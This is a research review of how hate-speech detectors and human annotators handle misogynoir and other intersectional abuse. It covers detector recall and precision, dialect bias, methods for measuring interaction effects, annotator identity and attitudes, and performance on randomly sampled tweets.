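Kwarteng, Coppolino Perfumi and colleagues (2021) collected 49,941 tweets for *Misogynoir*, all reacting to four Black women who had worked at Google or Pinterest and described on Twitter how the companies had treated them. The tweets include replies, quotations of the women's posts and other tweets that named them.

Existing word lists for racism and misogyny, even combined, found nothing useful when searching this collection for abuse. The team therefore wrote a list of 254 terms, based on research about Black women's experiences and on a sample of the tweets. Even this list mostly found tweets from supporters, who described racism and sexism with the same words that abusers used to deny them.

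In 2022 the same team labelled more of the tweets and used them to test two detectors, Google's Perspective and HateSonar, an open-source classifier trained on about 24,000 labelled tweets. After removing unclear cases, they had 162 tweets of misogynoir and 2,976 of support. They ran both detectors on a set of 300 tweets, half of them misogynoir, and then on all 3,138. They counted a tweet as flagged if its score was at least 0.5.

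| | HateSonar | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced set: share of misogynoir flagged (recall) | 19% | 33% |
| Balanced set: precision | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Full set: misogynoir flagged | 30 of 162 (19%) | 53 of 162 (33%) |
| Full set: supportive tweets flagged | 241 of 2,976 (8%) | 480 of 2,976 (16%) |
| Full set: precision | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Even the better detector missed two-thirds of the misogynoir. The paper's discussion gives lower detection rates for the balanced set, 9.3% and 17%, but those are shares of all 300 tweets, half of which are supportive. Precision falls sharply on the full set, where supportive tweets outnumber misogynoir by 18 to 1 and flagging tweets at random would give a precision of 0.05.

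The team also divided the misogynoir into types:

| Type | What the tweet does | Tweets | HateSonar flagged | Perspective flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial gaslighting | Denies that race had anything to do with the woman's treatment | 53 | 9 | 27 |
| Tone policing | Objects to how she complains, not to what she says | 22 | 7 | 9 |
| White centring | Judges her account by white people's norms and interests | 16 | 3 | 3 |
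| Defensiveness | Treats her complaint as an unfair attack | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| General | Makes some other hostile or dismissive comment | 62 | 10 | 11 |

Most of these groups are too small to rank, but the detectors seem to react to particular words. HateSonar often flagged tweets containing "racist" or "white", whoever the tweets supported, and Perspective often flagged swearing. The detectors missed "you got fired get over it", which has none of these words but which the team labelled as misogynoir.

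In the same data, Perspective also wrongly flagged 32 of the 112 tweets (29%) in which supporters described discrimination they had experienced themselves. It flagged misogynoir at a similar rate (33%), so a flag does little to distinguish these supporters' tweets from abuse. It flagged only 10% of the tweets that simply thanked the women.

How serious the low recall is depends on what one thinks a detector should catch. Many moderators would allow "get over it", and Perspective's main score estimates how likely people are to find a comment rude, not whether it is misogynoir. The three people who labelled the tweets also wrote the study. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.66 at first and 0.89 after they discussed the rules. Twitter had probably removed some of the worst abuse before anyone collected the tweets, so those that remained may be subtler than what the women received.

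The more serious gap is that the test has no comparison group. A detector might also miss two-thirds of the dismissive replies to white women, or to Black men, who complain about an employer. Kwarteng and colleagues had suggested such comparisons for future work. Without them, the test shows that two detectors handle misogynoir badly, but not that they handle it worse than other subtle abuse. Both detectors are now old, and no one seems to have published a rerun with current language models.

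In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple word-based classifiers on five Twitter corpora. One of these, which Zeerak Waseem published in 2016, has a separate class for tweets that are both racist and sexist. The classifier trained on that corpus found 62% of those tweets, compared with 73% of the sexist ones and 77% of the racist ones. This is limited evidence about combined identities, because the class does not separate attacks on a combined identity from two unrelated insults, and it may contain few tweets.

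### What HateCheck can and cannot test

Newer evaluations often use HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English test posts published in 2021. Many come from templates such as "I hate [group]", filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. These are all single identities, so even a perfect score doesn't measure how well a detector catches abuse of Black women or Muslim women.

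The results do suggest why detectors might behave oddly on combined identities. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) compared detectors on the same seven groups, using a related set of posts that GPT-3.5 wrote. The table shows its results for Perspective's "identity attack" score and for Llama Guard 3 (8B), a safety model from Meta.

| Target | Perspective: precision | Perspective: recall | Llama Guard 3: precision | Llama Guard 3: recall |
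|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Trans people | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Gay people | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Black people | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Disabled people | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Muslims | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Immigrants | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Both detectors miss much more hate against women than against Black people or Muslims. For Black people, false alarms are more common than missed hate. Jin and colleagues also inserted each group's name into the same HateCheck templates. All their models gave higher hate scores to sentences that named gay people, Black people or Muslims than to sentences that named women or disabled people.

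If those effects add up, a sentence about Black women should score between one about women and one about Black people. Detectors would then be more likely to flag a sentence that names a Black woman than one that names a woman without mentioning race, whether the sentence is abusive or harmless. This is a guess, since Jin and colleagues did not test combined groups, and it would not apply to tweets like those in the misogynoir corpus that mention no group.

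The differences are smaller in current language models, but they remain. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models on 421 HateCheck templates, each filled in with all seven groups in turn. Every model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and harmless posts) above 0.95 on the full HateCheck set. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The gap was small or absent for the other two models.

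In its explanations, Hy4 tended to describe a hateful sentence about "women like you" as one person's dislike of another, but the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates in which it missed the version about women. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which names sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. Such explanations are not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but these fit the pattern of errors.

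Inserting "Black women" into the 421 templates would be an easy and useful test of whether a detector treats the name of a combined group differently. But, as with the templates that Vidgen and colleagues banned, the sentences would contain no stereotype specific to Black women.

The British charity Glitch argues in *How Ofcom can improve Black women and girls’ safety online* that language models misread misogynoir because they rely on stereotypes, but the passage it quotes in support is about stereotypes of women in general. Glitch's earlier *Digital Misogynoir Report* analysed a million posts from five platforms, but it concerns how common misogynoir is, not how well detectors find it.

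### Harmless posts that detectors flag

Most research on wrongful flags concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans use. Davidson and colleagues applied their five classifiers to tweets that an earlier team had sorted by language. That team had matched the locations of 59.2 million tweets to US census data to learn which words were typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents.

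Davidson and colleagues kept users whose tweets, on average, scored at least 80% for the language of one group. This gave them 1.1 million tweets in language associated with Black users and 14.5 million in language associated with white users. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each collection and counted how many tweets each classifier put in a negative class. The rows below name each corpus by first author and year.

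| Training corpus | Class | Black-associated tweets | White-associated tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Golbeck, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta, 2018 | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

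HateSonar was trained on the 2017 Davidson corpus, which has the largest gap for hate speech in the table. The first two rows matter most for misogyny detection because a classifier trained on either corpus flags tweets in African American English as sexist about twice as often as other tweets.

The tweets have no labels for abuse, so nobody knows which of these flags were wrong. Some of the gap might reflect real differences in how often people use insults. To reduce this effect, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same word. Among tweets containing a common sexist slur, the classifier trained on the Founta corpus still labelled 7.4% of Black-associated tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of white-associated ones. Among tweets containing a variant of the N-word that many Black speakers use casually, most gaps shrank and some reversed. Vocabulary seems to explain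 much of the difference, though probably not all.

Race is also uncertain in this design. A Black woman who tweets in standard English would count as white-associated, and a white teenager who imitates Black slang might count as Black-associated. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues that avoids this weakness by using self-reported race. In that study, models trained on widely used corpora were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when the writers had identified themselves as African American.

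Davidson and colleagues did not consider tweet authors' gender, but Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) did in *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*. They studied crowdworkers' labels, not a detector's output, for the 91,951 tweets left in the Founta corpus after duplicates were removed. They estimated race with the same census-based language model and gender with a classifier they trained on another set of labelled tweets.

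Tweets in African American English were up to 3.7 times as likely as others to be labelled "abusive", and the user's apparent gender made little difference. Gender mattered more for the label "hateful", which tweets classed as African American and male were up to 77% more likely to get. Tweets classed as African American and female were only slightly more likely to get it than those classed as white and female. Adding an estimate of the user's party allegiance did not change these patterns.

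Maronikolakis and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, also found that tweets combining African American English with masculine language were disproportionately labeled hateful or offensive. Detectors built on BERT, a 2018 language model, reproduced this skew. Balancing the training data by race and gender made the detectors fairer by gender but not by race. So the best-known evidence that race and gender have a combined effect on people who write posts concerns Black men. It supports the claim that detectors over-flag Black women's dialect, but not the claim that they flag Black women more than Black men.

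Even that evidence depends on a gender classifier that was right only about 70% of the time. For example, if 8% of Black men's tweets and 5% of Black women's tweets were labelled hateful, and the classifier got a random 30% of each group wrong, the measured rates would be 7.1% and 5.9% for groups of equal size. The gap would shrink from 3 points to 1.2, so random errors would make Kim and colleagues underestimate the difference.

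However, the errors are unlikely to be random. The classifier infers gender from words, and if it treats swearing as a sign of a male author, the group called "African American male" will contain the tweets with the most swearing. Those are also the tweets annotators are most likely to call hateful, whoever wrote them. The study could then find an effect that does not exist. Kim and colleagues warn that their combined result may be sensitive to measurement error and should not be taken at face value. They recommend an experiment that varies the language directly.

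Later tests suggest that the dialect problem has persisted, though they do not separate writers by gender. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, scores African American English on average 1.8 times as high as standard English for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". A ratio of average scores can exaggerate the practical effect, because both averages may be far below the cut-off at which a platform acts. Ghimire therefore blames the choice of cut-off at least as much as the scores.

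A similar problem affects reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that the reward models they tested were about 4% less accurate on African American text. These models do not detect hate speech, but they influence how chatbots treat the dialect.

Wang and Song also measured how often the models flagged harmless posts as hateful. The rates differed between groups on the full HateCheck set, but the differences largely disappeared when the sentences were the same for every group. They came from slurs that members of a group use about themselves, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. For these four models, wrongful flags therefore have more to do with how a group's members talk than with mentions of the group.

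Other detectors still react to mentions of identity groups. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) reports that the Moderate Hate Speech API flagged a tweet saying that a disabled Black woman had invented the walker, and a mild remark about "the older black generation" written in African American English. Two examples can't establish an error rate, but the first shows that a detector can treat a post celebrating a Black woman as an attack.

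### Is the combination worse than the sum of its parts?

If a test found that a detector missed a larger share of abuse of Black women than of abuse of white women or Black men, this would not by itself show that race and gender interact. Two independent weaknesses, one in detecting racist abuse and one in detecting misogynistic abuse, could produce the same result.

The usual test uses four error rates:

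interaction = error(both) − error(first) − error(second) + error(neither)

Applying it to missed abuse requires the share of attacks that a detector misses against Black women (both identities), white women (the first only), Black men (the second only) and white men (neither). The table shows three invented detectors whose miss rates differ from one another only for Black women.

| Detector | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Expected for Black women | Interaction |
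|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 18% | 28% | 28% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 20% | 18% | 40% | 28% | +12 points |
| C | 10% | 20% | 18% | 23% | 28% | −5 points |

The expected rate for Black women is 28%, which is a 10% baseline plus 10 points for gender and 8 for race. All three detectors do worst on Black women, but only Detector B does worse than the separate effects predict. Tests on white women and Black men would have revealed all of Detector A's problem but missed 12 points of Detector B's.

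*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows how often audits confuse additive effects with intersectional bias. In its example, a model rates women three points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims four points higher than Hindus on depression. A Muslim woman is then five points away from a Hindu man (the square root of 3² + 4²), while a Hindu woman is three points away from him and a Muslim man four. An audit that looks for combinations "worse than each part" would report an intersectional bias, although the two effects only add.

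One test of this problem used 150 artificial datasets that contained no interactions, with 738 pairs of identities searched in each. The common method, which checks whether a combination is further from the average than each part, wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset. This is partly because the method estimates what chance would produce by shuffling identity labels among people. Shuffling removes the separate effects of each identity along with any interaction, so ordinary separate effects look too large to be chance.

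Their alternative fits a model in which every identity has its own effect and no two interact, then measures how far each combination differs from the model's prediction. It flagged an average of 0.09 pairs per dataset. When they planted real interactions, it found 84% of them, compared with 32% for the common method after they had corrected its allowance for chance.

Their measure compares a group with overall averages instead of a "neither" group. With two identities and equal group sizes, it gives a quarter of the four-rate formula's result, so Detector B would score 3 points instead of 12. Published interactions are therefore directly comparable only when they use the same version.

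They then asked language models to rate the personalities of 10,000 invented Indian people who varied in gender identity, sexual orientation, caste, religion, age and class. Across 13 open models, their method flagged an average of 3.0% of the pairs and the common method 7.1%, and both methods flagged only about nine of the same pairs per model. Gender identity and sexual orientation had the strongest interactions. Comparing versions of the same invented person that differed only in identity also showed an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. These results measure the traits that models attribute to people rather than errors in detecting hate, but the method would also apply to hate detection.

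An interaction of zero can be falsely reassuring, since Detector A still misses almost three times as many attacks on Black women as on white men. Crenshaw counts that double burden as discrimination too. Developers need both the total error, which shows who is badly served, and the interaction, which shows whether tests on single identities could have predicted that error.

The result also depends on whether the effects are assumed to add or multiply. In the table, being a woman doubles the miss rate and being Black multiplies it by 1.8, so multiplying the effects predicts a miss rate of 36% for Black women. By that standard, Detector A does better than expected, at 28%. Kim and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies odds, so their combined effect is not directly comparable with one from the formula above.

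Cut-offs can also create interactions between identities. For example, a detector might give a harmless post a score of 0.35, adding 0.10 if it mentions women and 0.10 if it mentions Black people. With a cut-off of 0.50, neither mention alone causes a flag, but both together do, even though the scores simply add. *HInter* (Souani, 2025) searched for failures of this kind in 18 language models by changing identity words one at a time and then together. In 16.62% of the intersectional errors, neither single change had caused an error. Testing one identity at a time would have given some warning of the rest.

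Measuring an interaction takes far more data than measuring one error rate. If a detector misclassifies 30% of posts in every group, about 320 posts are enough to estimate one group's error rate to within 5 percentage points. Estimating the interaction with the same precision takes about 1,300 posts in each of the four groups, or 5,200 in all. With 150 posts per group, the margin is about 15 points, wider than the effect in Detector B. Using the same sentences in all four groups usually reduces the number of posts needed, which is a good reason to use templates despite their artificial wording.

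Adding posts about Black women to HateCheck would not be enough to calculate an interaction between race and gender. It has posts about women but none about white women specifically, and posts about Black people but none about Black men. The calculation also requires attacks on white men, which would not count as hateful under definitions of hate speech that protect only marginalised groups. Someone using such a definition could compare Black women with white women and Black men, but could not calculate the interaction.

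### Dalit women, Muslim women and trans women of colour

There is even less evidence for these groups. No published test seems to measure how often detectors miss abuse aimed at Dalit women, whose communities the caste system has long treated as "untouchable". *HateDay* (2024), a study of tweets from a single day, lists the targets of five Indian corpora. Two include both caste and gender, but they may not contain attacks on Dalit women.

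The Uli corpus, which Indian activists helped to design, has no label for caste. *Breaking the Silence Detecting and Mitigating Gendered Abuse* (2024) describes a system built for a competition on that corpus and uses the same labels, so its results cannot be broken down by caste.

At least one labelling scheme, in *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025), covers comments that degrade Muslim women through their clothing, their supposed lack of autonomy or the combination of gender and religion. No published test seems to report separately how well detectors recognise such posts. The labels in Inters8 would allow a first test, but they come from abuse of one woman. In the test by Jin and colleagues, Perspective caught 95% of the hate against Muslims but only 62% of the hate against women, so its chance of catching a post that mocks a woman's headscarf could depend heavily on whether it treats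 the post as religious or gendered abuse.

For trans women of colour, the closest evidence covers one identity at a time. HateCheck doesn't separate trans women from trans men or record race. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) finds a bias against the way gender-queer people write, which may affect trans women of colour alongside any bias against their dialect. No one has tested whether the combined effect is the sum of the two biases or greater.

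## Who labels the posts, and what happens when they disagree

Every error rate in the previous section measures how often a detector disagrees with labels that people chose. For example, three researchers decided which tweets in the misogynoir test were abusive, and other readers might have decided differently. This is hard to check for most corpora because their creators say little about the annotators and publish only one final label per post.

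### Who the annotators are

Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed 63 gender-abuse corpora. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, labelled 16 (25%) of them. Academics and students, including some of the corpora's own creators, labelled 19 (30%). For the other 28 or so, the creators used other people or did not say who labelled the posts. Abercrombie and colleagues count nine corpora with full information about the annotators but name only eight. Hate-speech corpora more generally also lack information about annotators. *Web(er) of Hate* lists annotators' ages as reported for only 33 of its 135 corpora.

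The word "expert" is not very informative, because its meaning varies by corpus. It can refer to students of gender studies, newspaper moderators or people the researchers had trained, and some teams never define it. Abercrombie and colleagues found only one team that reported whether its annotators had been victims of online abuse, and no evidence that any team had worked with organisations that support victims. The Uli corpus, which Indian activists helped to design and label, appeared after their search.

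Such annotators are hard to recruit responsibly, because reading abuse for hours can harm anyone and may retraumatise people who have experienced it. Yet few of the 63 teams describe any measures to protect annotators, and only two papers report an ethical review.

Some newer teams choose annotators more carefully. Bazaid and Zubiaga accepted only citizens of the country whose comments they labelled who were born and still lived there, and put at least one woman on each panel of three. Passos and colleagues give the age, gender and education of all three of their Brazilian annotators, and acknowledge that having only one woman among them is a limitation.

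### What a majority vote discards

When annotators disagree, most teams keep the majority's answer. For 57 of the 63 corpora, the teams published only a single final label for each post.

In *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024), Black participants immediately recognised the stereotype in the question "Do Black people find it hard to swim?", while non-Black participants overlooked it. If two of three annotators see an innocent question and the third has often heard it as an insult, a majority vote labels the post "not abusive", just as if all three had found it harmless. A detector trained on that label learns to ignore such posts, and if the post is in the test set, a detector that flags it is scored as wrong.

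Who is on the panel can matter a great deal. For illustration, the next table assumes that 90% of Black women annotators and 30% of other annotators would recognise a certain insult as misogynoir.

| Panel of three | Chance that the majority label is "abusive" |
|---|---|
| No Black women | 22% |
| One Black woman | 47% |
| Two Black women | 86% |
| Three Black women | 97% |

Hiring more annotators from the general pool makes a majority vote more likely to miss the insult. If one annotator in ten is a Black woman, 36% of the pool would recognise it. A random panel of three would label it abusive 30% of the time, and a random panel of 23 only 8% of the time, because a larger panel reflects the pool's majority opinion more accurately and most of the pool does not recognise the insult.

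The Brazilian annotators all agreed on 687 of 816 texts (84.2%), so majority voting mattered only for the other 129. Majority voting matters more when annotators differ in how readily they see sexism. In one of Bazaid and Zubiaga's three country panels, one annotator marked 33.2% of the comments as sexist and another marked 55.3%.

A majority vote removes mistakes, such as when a lone annotator misses a joke or clicks the wrong button. But it also removes informed minority readings, and nobody can tell the two apart afterwards without the individual labels.

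### Does the annotator's identity change the label?

According to standpoint theory, which the philosopher Sandra Harding helped to develop, only people with the relevant experience can recognise some subtle forms of abuse. Kwarteng and colleagues tested this idea for misogynoir in *Understanding Misogynoir* (2023), a study separate from their tests of detectors. They asked Black women, Black men, white women and white men to label the same messages. Unlike the other experiments described here, this design can show whether Black women's judgements differ by more than the separate effects of race and gender would predict. According to an Open University announcement, the study aimed to understand how the privileges associated with race and gender affect annotation.

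In an Open University podcast, the co-author Miriam Fernandez said that people who had not experienced this kind of hate sometimes failed to recognise it. She gave no figures for how far the four groups differed. She also said that every message was an instance of misogynoir. If so, the experiment could measure how much abuse each group missed but not how often it mistook harmless messages for abuse, and an annotator who marked everything as abusive would have got a perfect score.

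That second kind of error is common. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 people in the United States rated how toxic 6,822 English posts would be to the group each post was about. Each post received three ratings from members of that group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, which fits the idea that outsiders miss harm. But they rated posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did.

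These findings may be compatible. The *ModelCitizens* posts come from a set of machine-written sentences about minority groups. An outsider who sees a sentence about Black people may guess that it could offend and rate it cautiously, but would have no reason for caution when a post relies on a stereotype they don't know. Outsiders would then overestimate the harm in posts that are openly about a group and underestimate it in coded ones.

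Suvarna and colleagues treat the insiders' ratings as correct, but they matched annotators to one identity at a time. A white woman counts as an insider for posts about women and a Black man for posts about Black people, so either could count as an insider for an attack on Black women.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) covers the most countries of these studies. It analysed 6,920 English and Spanish tweets that 725 annotators from 45 countries had labelled as sexist or not, with six annotators per tweet. Men and women did not differ significantly in how they labelled tweets. Annotators with only a high-school education and Latino annotators were less likely than the comparison groups to call a tweet sexist.

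The effects of race and region are harder to interpret. In their model, Black annotators have 5.5 times the odds of white annotators of calling a tweet sexist, but the results table has no significance mark for this effect. Annotators living in Africa have 0.06 times the odds of those living in Europe. The two effects multiply, so the model predicts that a Black annotator in Africa has about 0.3 times the odds of a white annotator in Europe. The conclusion that Black annotators are more sensitive to sexism therefore cannot apply to everyone and would be a poor guide for recruiting annotators in Nigeria.

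The abstract also states that demographics explain 8% of the variation in labels, but the paper's figures do not support this. The model puts the variance at 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between individual annotators and 0.30 between languages. A model of this type also has a fixed error variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The first three variances make up 92.3% of the total, which is exactly the share that the paper attributes mostly to differences between tweets. The remaining 8% is the error term, which does not measure the effect of demographics. The variance between annotators is about 13% of the total, which suggests that individuals who share a demographic profile still differ considerably.

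Outside the United States and Europe, the evidence on how annotators' identities affect their labels comes mainly from small panels. For *Let-Mi* (2021), a corpus of misogyny in Levantine Arabic, the two female annotators agreed more with each other (kappa 0.86) than with the one male annotator (0.82 and 0.81). The women were more likely to see a violent threat in a tweet telling a woman she seemed to want a slap. But with only one man, the gap could reflect his personality as easily as his gender. The 2026 corpora from Brazil, from three Arab countries and from India, Kenya and Nigeria have the same limitation, because each post has only three annotators.

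### What attitudes add

Two women of the same race may disagree about whether a post is sexist because they hold different views of sexism. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, asked 109 US crowdworkers to label tweets addressed to public figures likely to attract misogyny. Two of the researchers and a legal expert on the team judged 50 of the 140 tweets to be hateful. Each worker first marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then sorted another 15 into five types of hate speech or "not hate speech". The workers then answered questionnaires on personality, morality and sexist attitudes.

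In the first task, left-leaning workers agreed with the experts on 70% of tweets, right-leaning workers on 63% and centrists on 58%. Right-leaning workers marked 41.5% of tweets as hate speech, compared with 28.9% for left-leaning workers. Workers with higher scores for benevolent sexism, the view that women are delicate and need men's protection, also marked more tweets as hate speech and agreed less with the experts. Women marked 42% of tweets in the first task and men 31%, but the difference was not significant in the second task. Hettiachchi and colleagues did not ask about race.

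The poor quality of the labels makes these correlations less convincing. Agreement on whether a tweet was hate speech was low in both tasks, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.15. In the first task, workers marked 279 of 556 hateful tweets (50%) and 268 of 970 harmless ones (28%) as hate speech. They were right 64% of the time, about as often as someone who always answered "not hate speech". Some workers may have paid little attention, although the team had excluded those who failed either of two attention checks. A person clicking at random would mark too many tweets, disagree with the experts and give middling answers about sexism. A few such people could create a link between sexist attitudes and excessive flagging.

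The form itself had a larger effect than politics or gender. Workers marked 28% of the harmless tweets as hateful when asked a yes-or-no question, and 50% when they could choose among five types of hate speech. For the hateful tweets, the share rose from 50% to 75%. Adding options seems to make workers mark more tweets as hateful, though every worker did the tasks in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have contributed. Corpus builders who add finer labels should probably ask the yes-or-no question first.

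Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, recruited 43 crowdworkers in the UK to relabel 1,600 posts, three-quarters of them from EDOS. They collected up to 23 labels per post and measured three of the workers' attitudes. Workers with high scores for right-wing authoritarianism, which includes support for traditional roles, were more likely to call a post sexist. Those who approved of social hierarchies, or who thought feminism had gone too far, were less likely to. Men's odds of calling a post sexist were about three times women's, but this result was no longer significant after a correction for testing several effects at once.

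High authoritarianism scores multiplied the odds by about 14, with a 95% interval from 2 to about 90. The effect was not significant among workers with very high scores, which Jiang and colleagues could not explain. Their pilot, *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence*, had found no correlation between attitudes and labels, though ethnicity did seem to be related to the labels. Workers in the later study agreed barely more than chance would predict, with an alpha of 0.02. Attitudes plausibly affect labels, but the later study can't show by how much.

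| Study | Annotators | Material | How it treats race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwarteng and colleagues (2023) | Black and white women and men | Misogynoir messages | Jointly |
| Suvarna and colleagues | 828 in the US | 6,822 posts about eight groups | One identity at a time |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | 725 from 45 countries | 6,920 tweets | Both, as separate effects |
| Hettiachchi and colleagues | 109 in the US | 140 tweets | Gender only |
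| Jiang and colleagues | 43 in the UK | 1,600 posts | Gender, with no combinations |

The 2026 work on annotators has not closed this gap. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links both ethnicity and gender to polarised toxicity ratings but lists them as separate attributes. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) uses 44,813 ratings from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and divides annotators only into white people and people of colour. Mohammadi and colleagues could have tested the combination of ethnicity and gender, because their data include Black women and they had already sorted annotators into 56 demographic profiles, but their model has no term for it.

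### Fixed rules or kept disagreement

As Abercrombie and colleagues summarise it, Paul Röttger and colleagues proposed in 2022 that annotation tasks lie on a scale from prescriptive, where annotators apply a fixed rule, to descriptive, where they use their own judgement. Disagreement at the prescriptive end means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, while at the descriptive end it is part of the result.

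A platform has good reasons to want a rule, because it has to treat similar posts alike and because a user whose post it removes can dispute a rule more easily than a stranger's opinion. Rules and discussion can also raise agreement among annotators, as they did for the misogynoir tweets. Dutta and colleagues describe another team that held several rounds of discussion, trained its annotators on gender issues and let them mark a post as "unclear".

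A written rule is not enough to make annotators agree, though. Jiang and colleagues gave their workers the relevant parts of the original guidelines, but the workers still hardly agreed. By majority vote, they labelled 503 posts as abusive, compared with 346 in the original data. The original EDOS annotators had practised on pilot tasks, so training may have mattered more than the wording of the guidelines.

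Agreement among annotators also doesn't show that a labelling rule is good. *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (2022) aimed to reproduce the everyday judgement of moderators, and seven of its eight annotators were experienced moderators. That is sensible for a newspaper that wants help with its own forum, but a detector trained on these labels will also miss what the moderators habitually overlook. High agreement among them would make this harder to notice.

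But whoever writes the rule can include knowledge that most annotators lack. Fernandez says that when her group defined unfamiliar terms for annotators, including white men, their labels moved closer to those of minority annotators. She names no study and gives no figures, but the idea is plausible, and it weakens the strongest version of standpoint theory. A guideline that explains the stereotype of the angry Black woman could help all three annotators recognise it, so the label would not depend on one person's vote. It would not help with stereotypes its writers didn't know about.

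Descriptive annotation asks for annotators' own opinions, but paid annotators may not give them. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine crowdworkers, most of whom put the instructions before their personal views. One avoided subjective answers because some clients refuse to pay for them. Another had learned from earlier tasks that "true" hate speech involves a call to violence, and might apply that rule even when asked for a personal view. Only one, who had long experience on the platform, felt free to take a personal stance. Researchers who want honest disagreement should probably promise to pay annotators whatever they answer.

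Even honest disagreement is worth keeping only if people would give the same answers again. With an alpha of 0.02, most of the differences between workers may be noise. One check is to show people the same post twice, as Bazaid and Zubiaga did by repeating one earlier comment in each later session. If a dissenter gives the same answer weeks apart, that answer is much more likely to be a considered view.

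A platform that keeps each annotator's label must still decide whether to remove a post, including whether one vote in three is enough and whether votes from the targeted group should count for more. These decisions are rules too, so the descriptive approach only postpones the prescriptive question. But the platform can set a different threshold for each purpose, and change it later, without paying for new labels. One vote might be enough to hide a post from a user who has asked for strict filtering, while removing it for everyone might take a majority.

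Researchers have also tried to predict how particular people would label a post. *A multitask learning framework for leveraging subjectivity of annotators to identify misogyny* (2024) trains a model on the views of six groups, defined by gender and age but not race. Jiang and colleagues gave the language model FLAN-T5 information about each annotator's background and attitudes. Its macro-F1 at predicting individual labels rose from 0.61 to 0.65, but after further training the gain was only about two points, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 did worse with the same information.

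Asking a model to imagine the annotator without any examples of that person's labels works no better. Mohammadi and colleagues instructed four models to answer as people with given demographics. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on English tweets fell from 0.79 to 0.78, and Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on Spanish tweets fell from 0.64 to 0.58. These models are now old, and newer ones might imitate people better. But checking whether a model imitated Black women accurately would still require labels from Black women.

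It would be cheaper to send only disputed posts to a second panel from the targeted group. In the Brazilian corpus, that would have meant 129 of 816 texts. This works only if someone on the first panel objects to the post. With the illustrative figures used earlier, at least one person would object to the insult 66% of the time on a panel with no Black women, and 95% of the time on a panel with one. Under a majority vote, the panel with one Black woman would label the insult abusive only 47% of the time.

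## How accurate detectors are on an ordinary day's posts

Most teams search for posts that are likely to be abusive, so their tests are unrealistic even when the labels are careful. *HateDay* instead samples at random from every public tweet posted on 21 September 2022, which another team had downloaded about ten minutes after each was posted. It includes 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 20,000 for each of four countries (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive (abusive or profane without attacking a protected group) or neutral.

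In every sample, fewer than 2% of the tweets were hateful. Publicly available detectors scored an average precision of 9.4% on these tweets, against 40% on academic corpora and 87.2% on functional tests such as HateCheck. The 9.4% figure must include the weaker models, because the best scores for each language average well above it.

The best scores average 23.1% for European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. English has by far the most labelled data but reaches only 10.1%. India has the highest score of any country, 42.9%, and Kenya has 9.1%.

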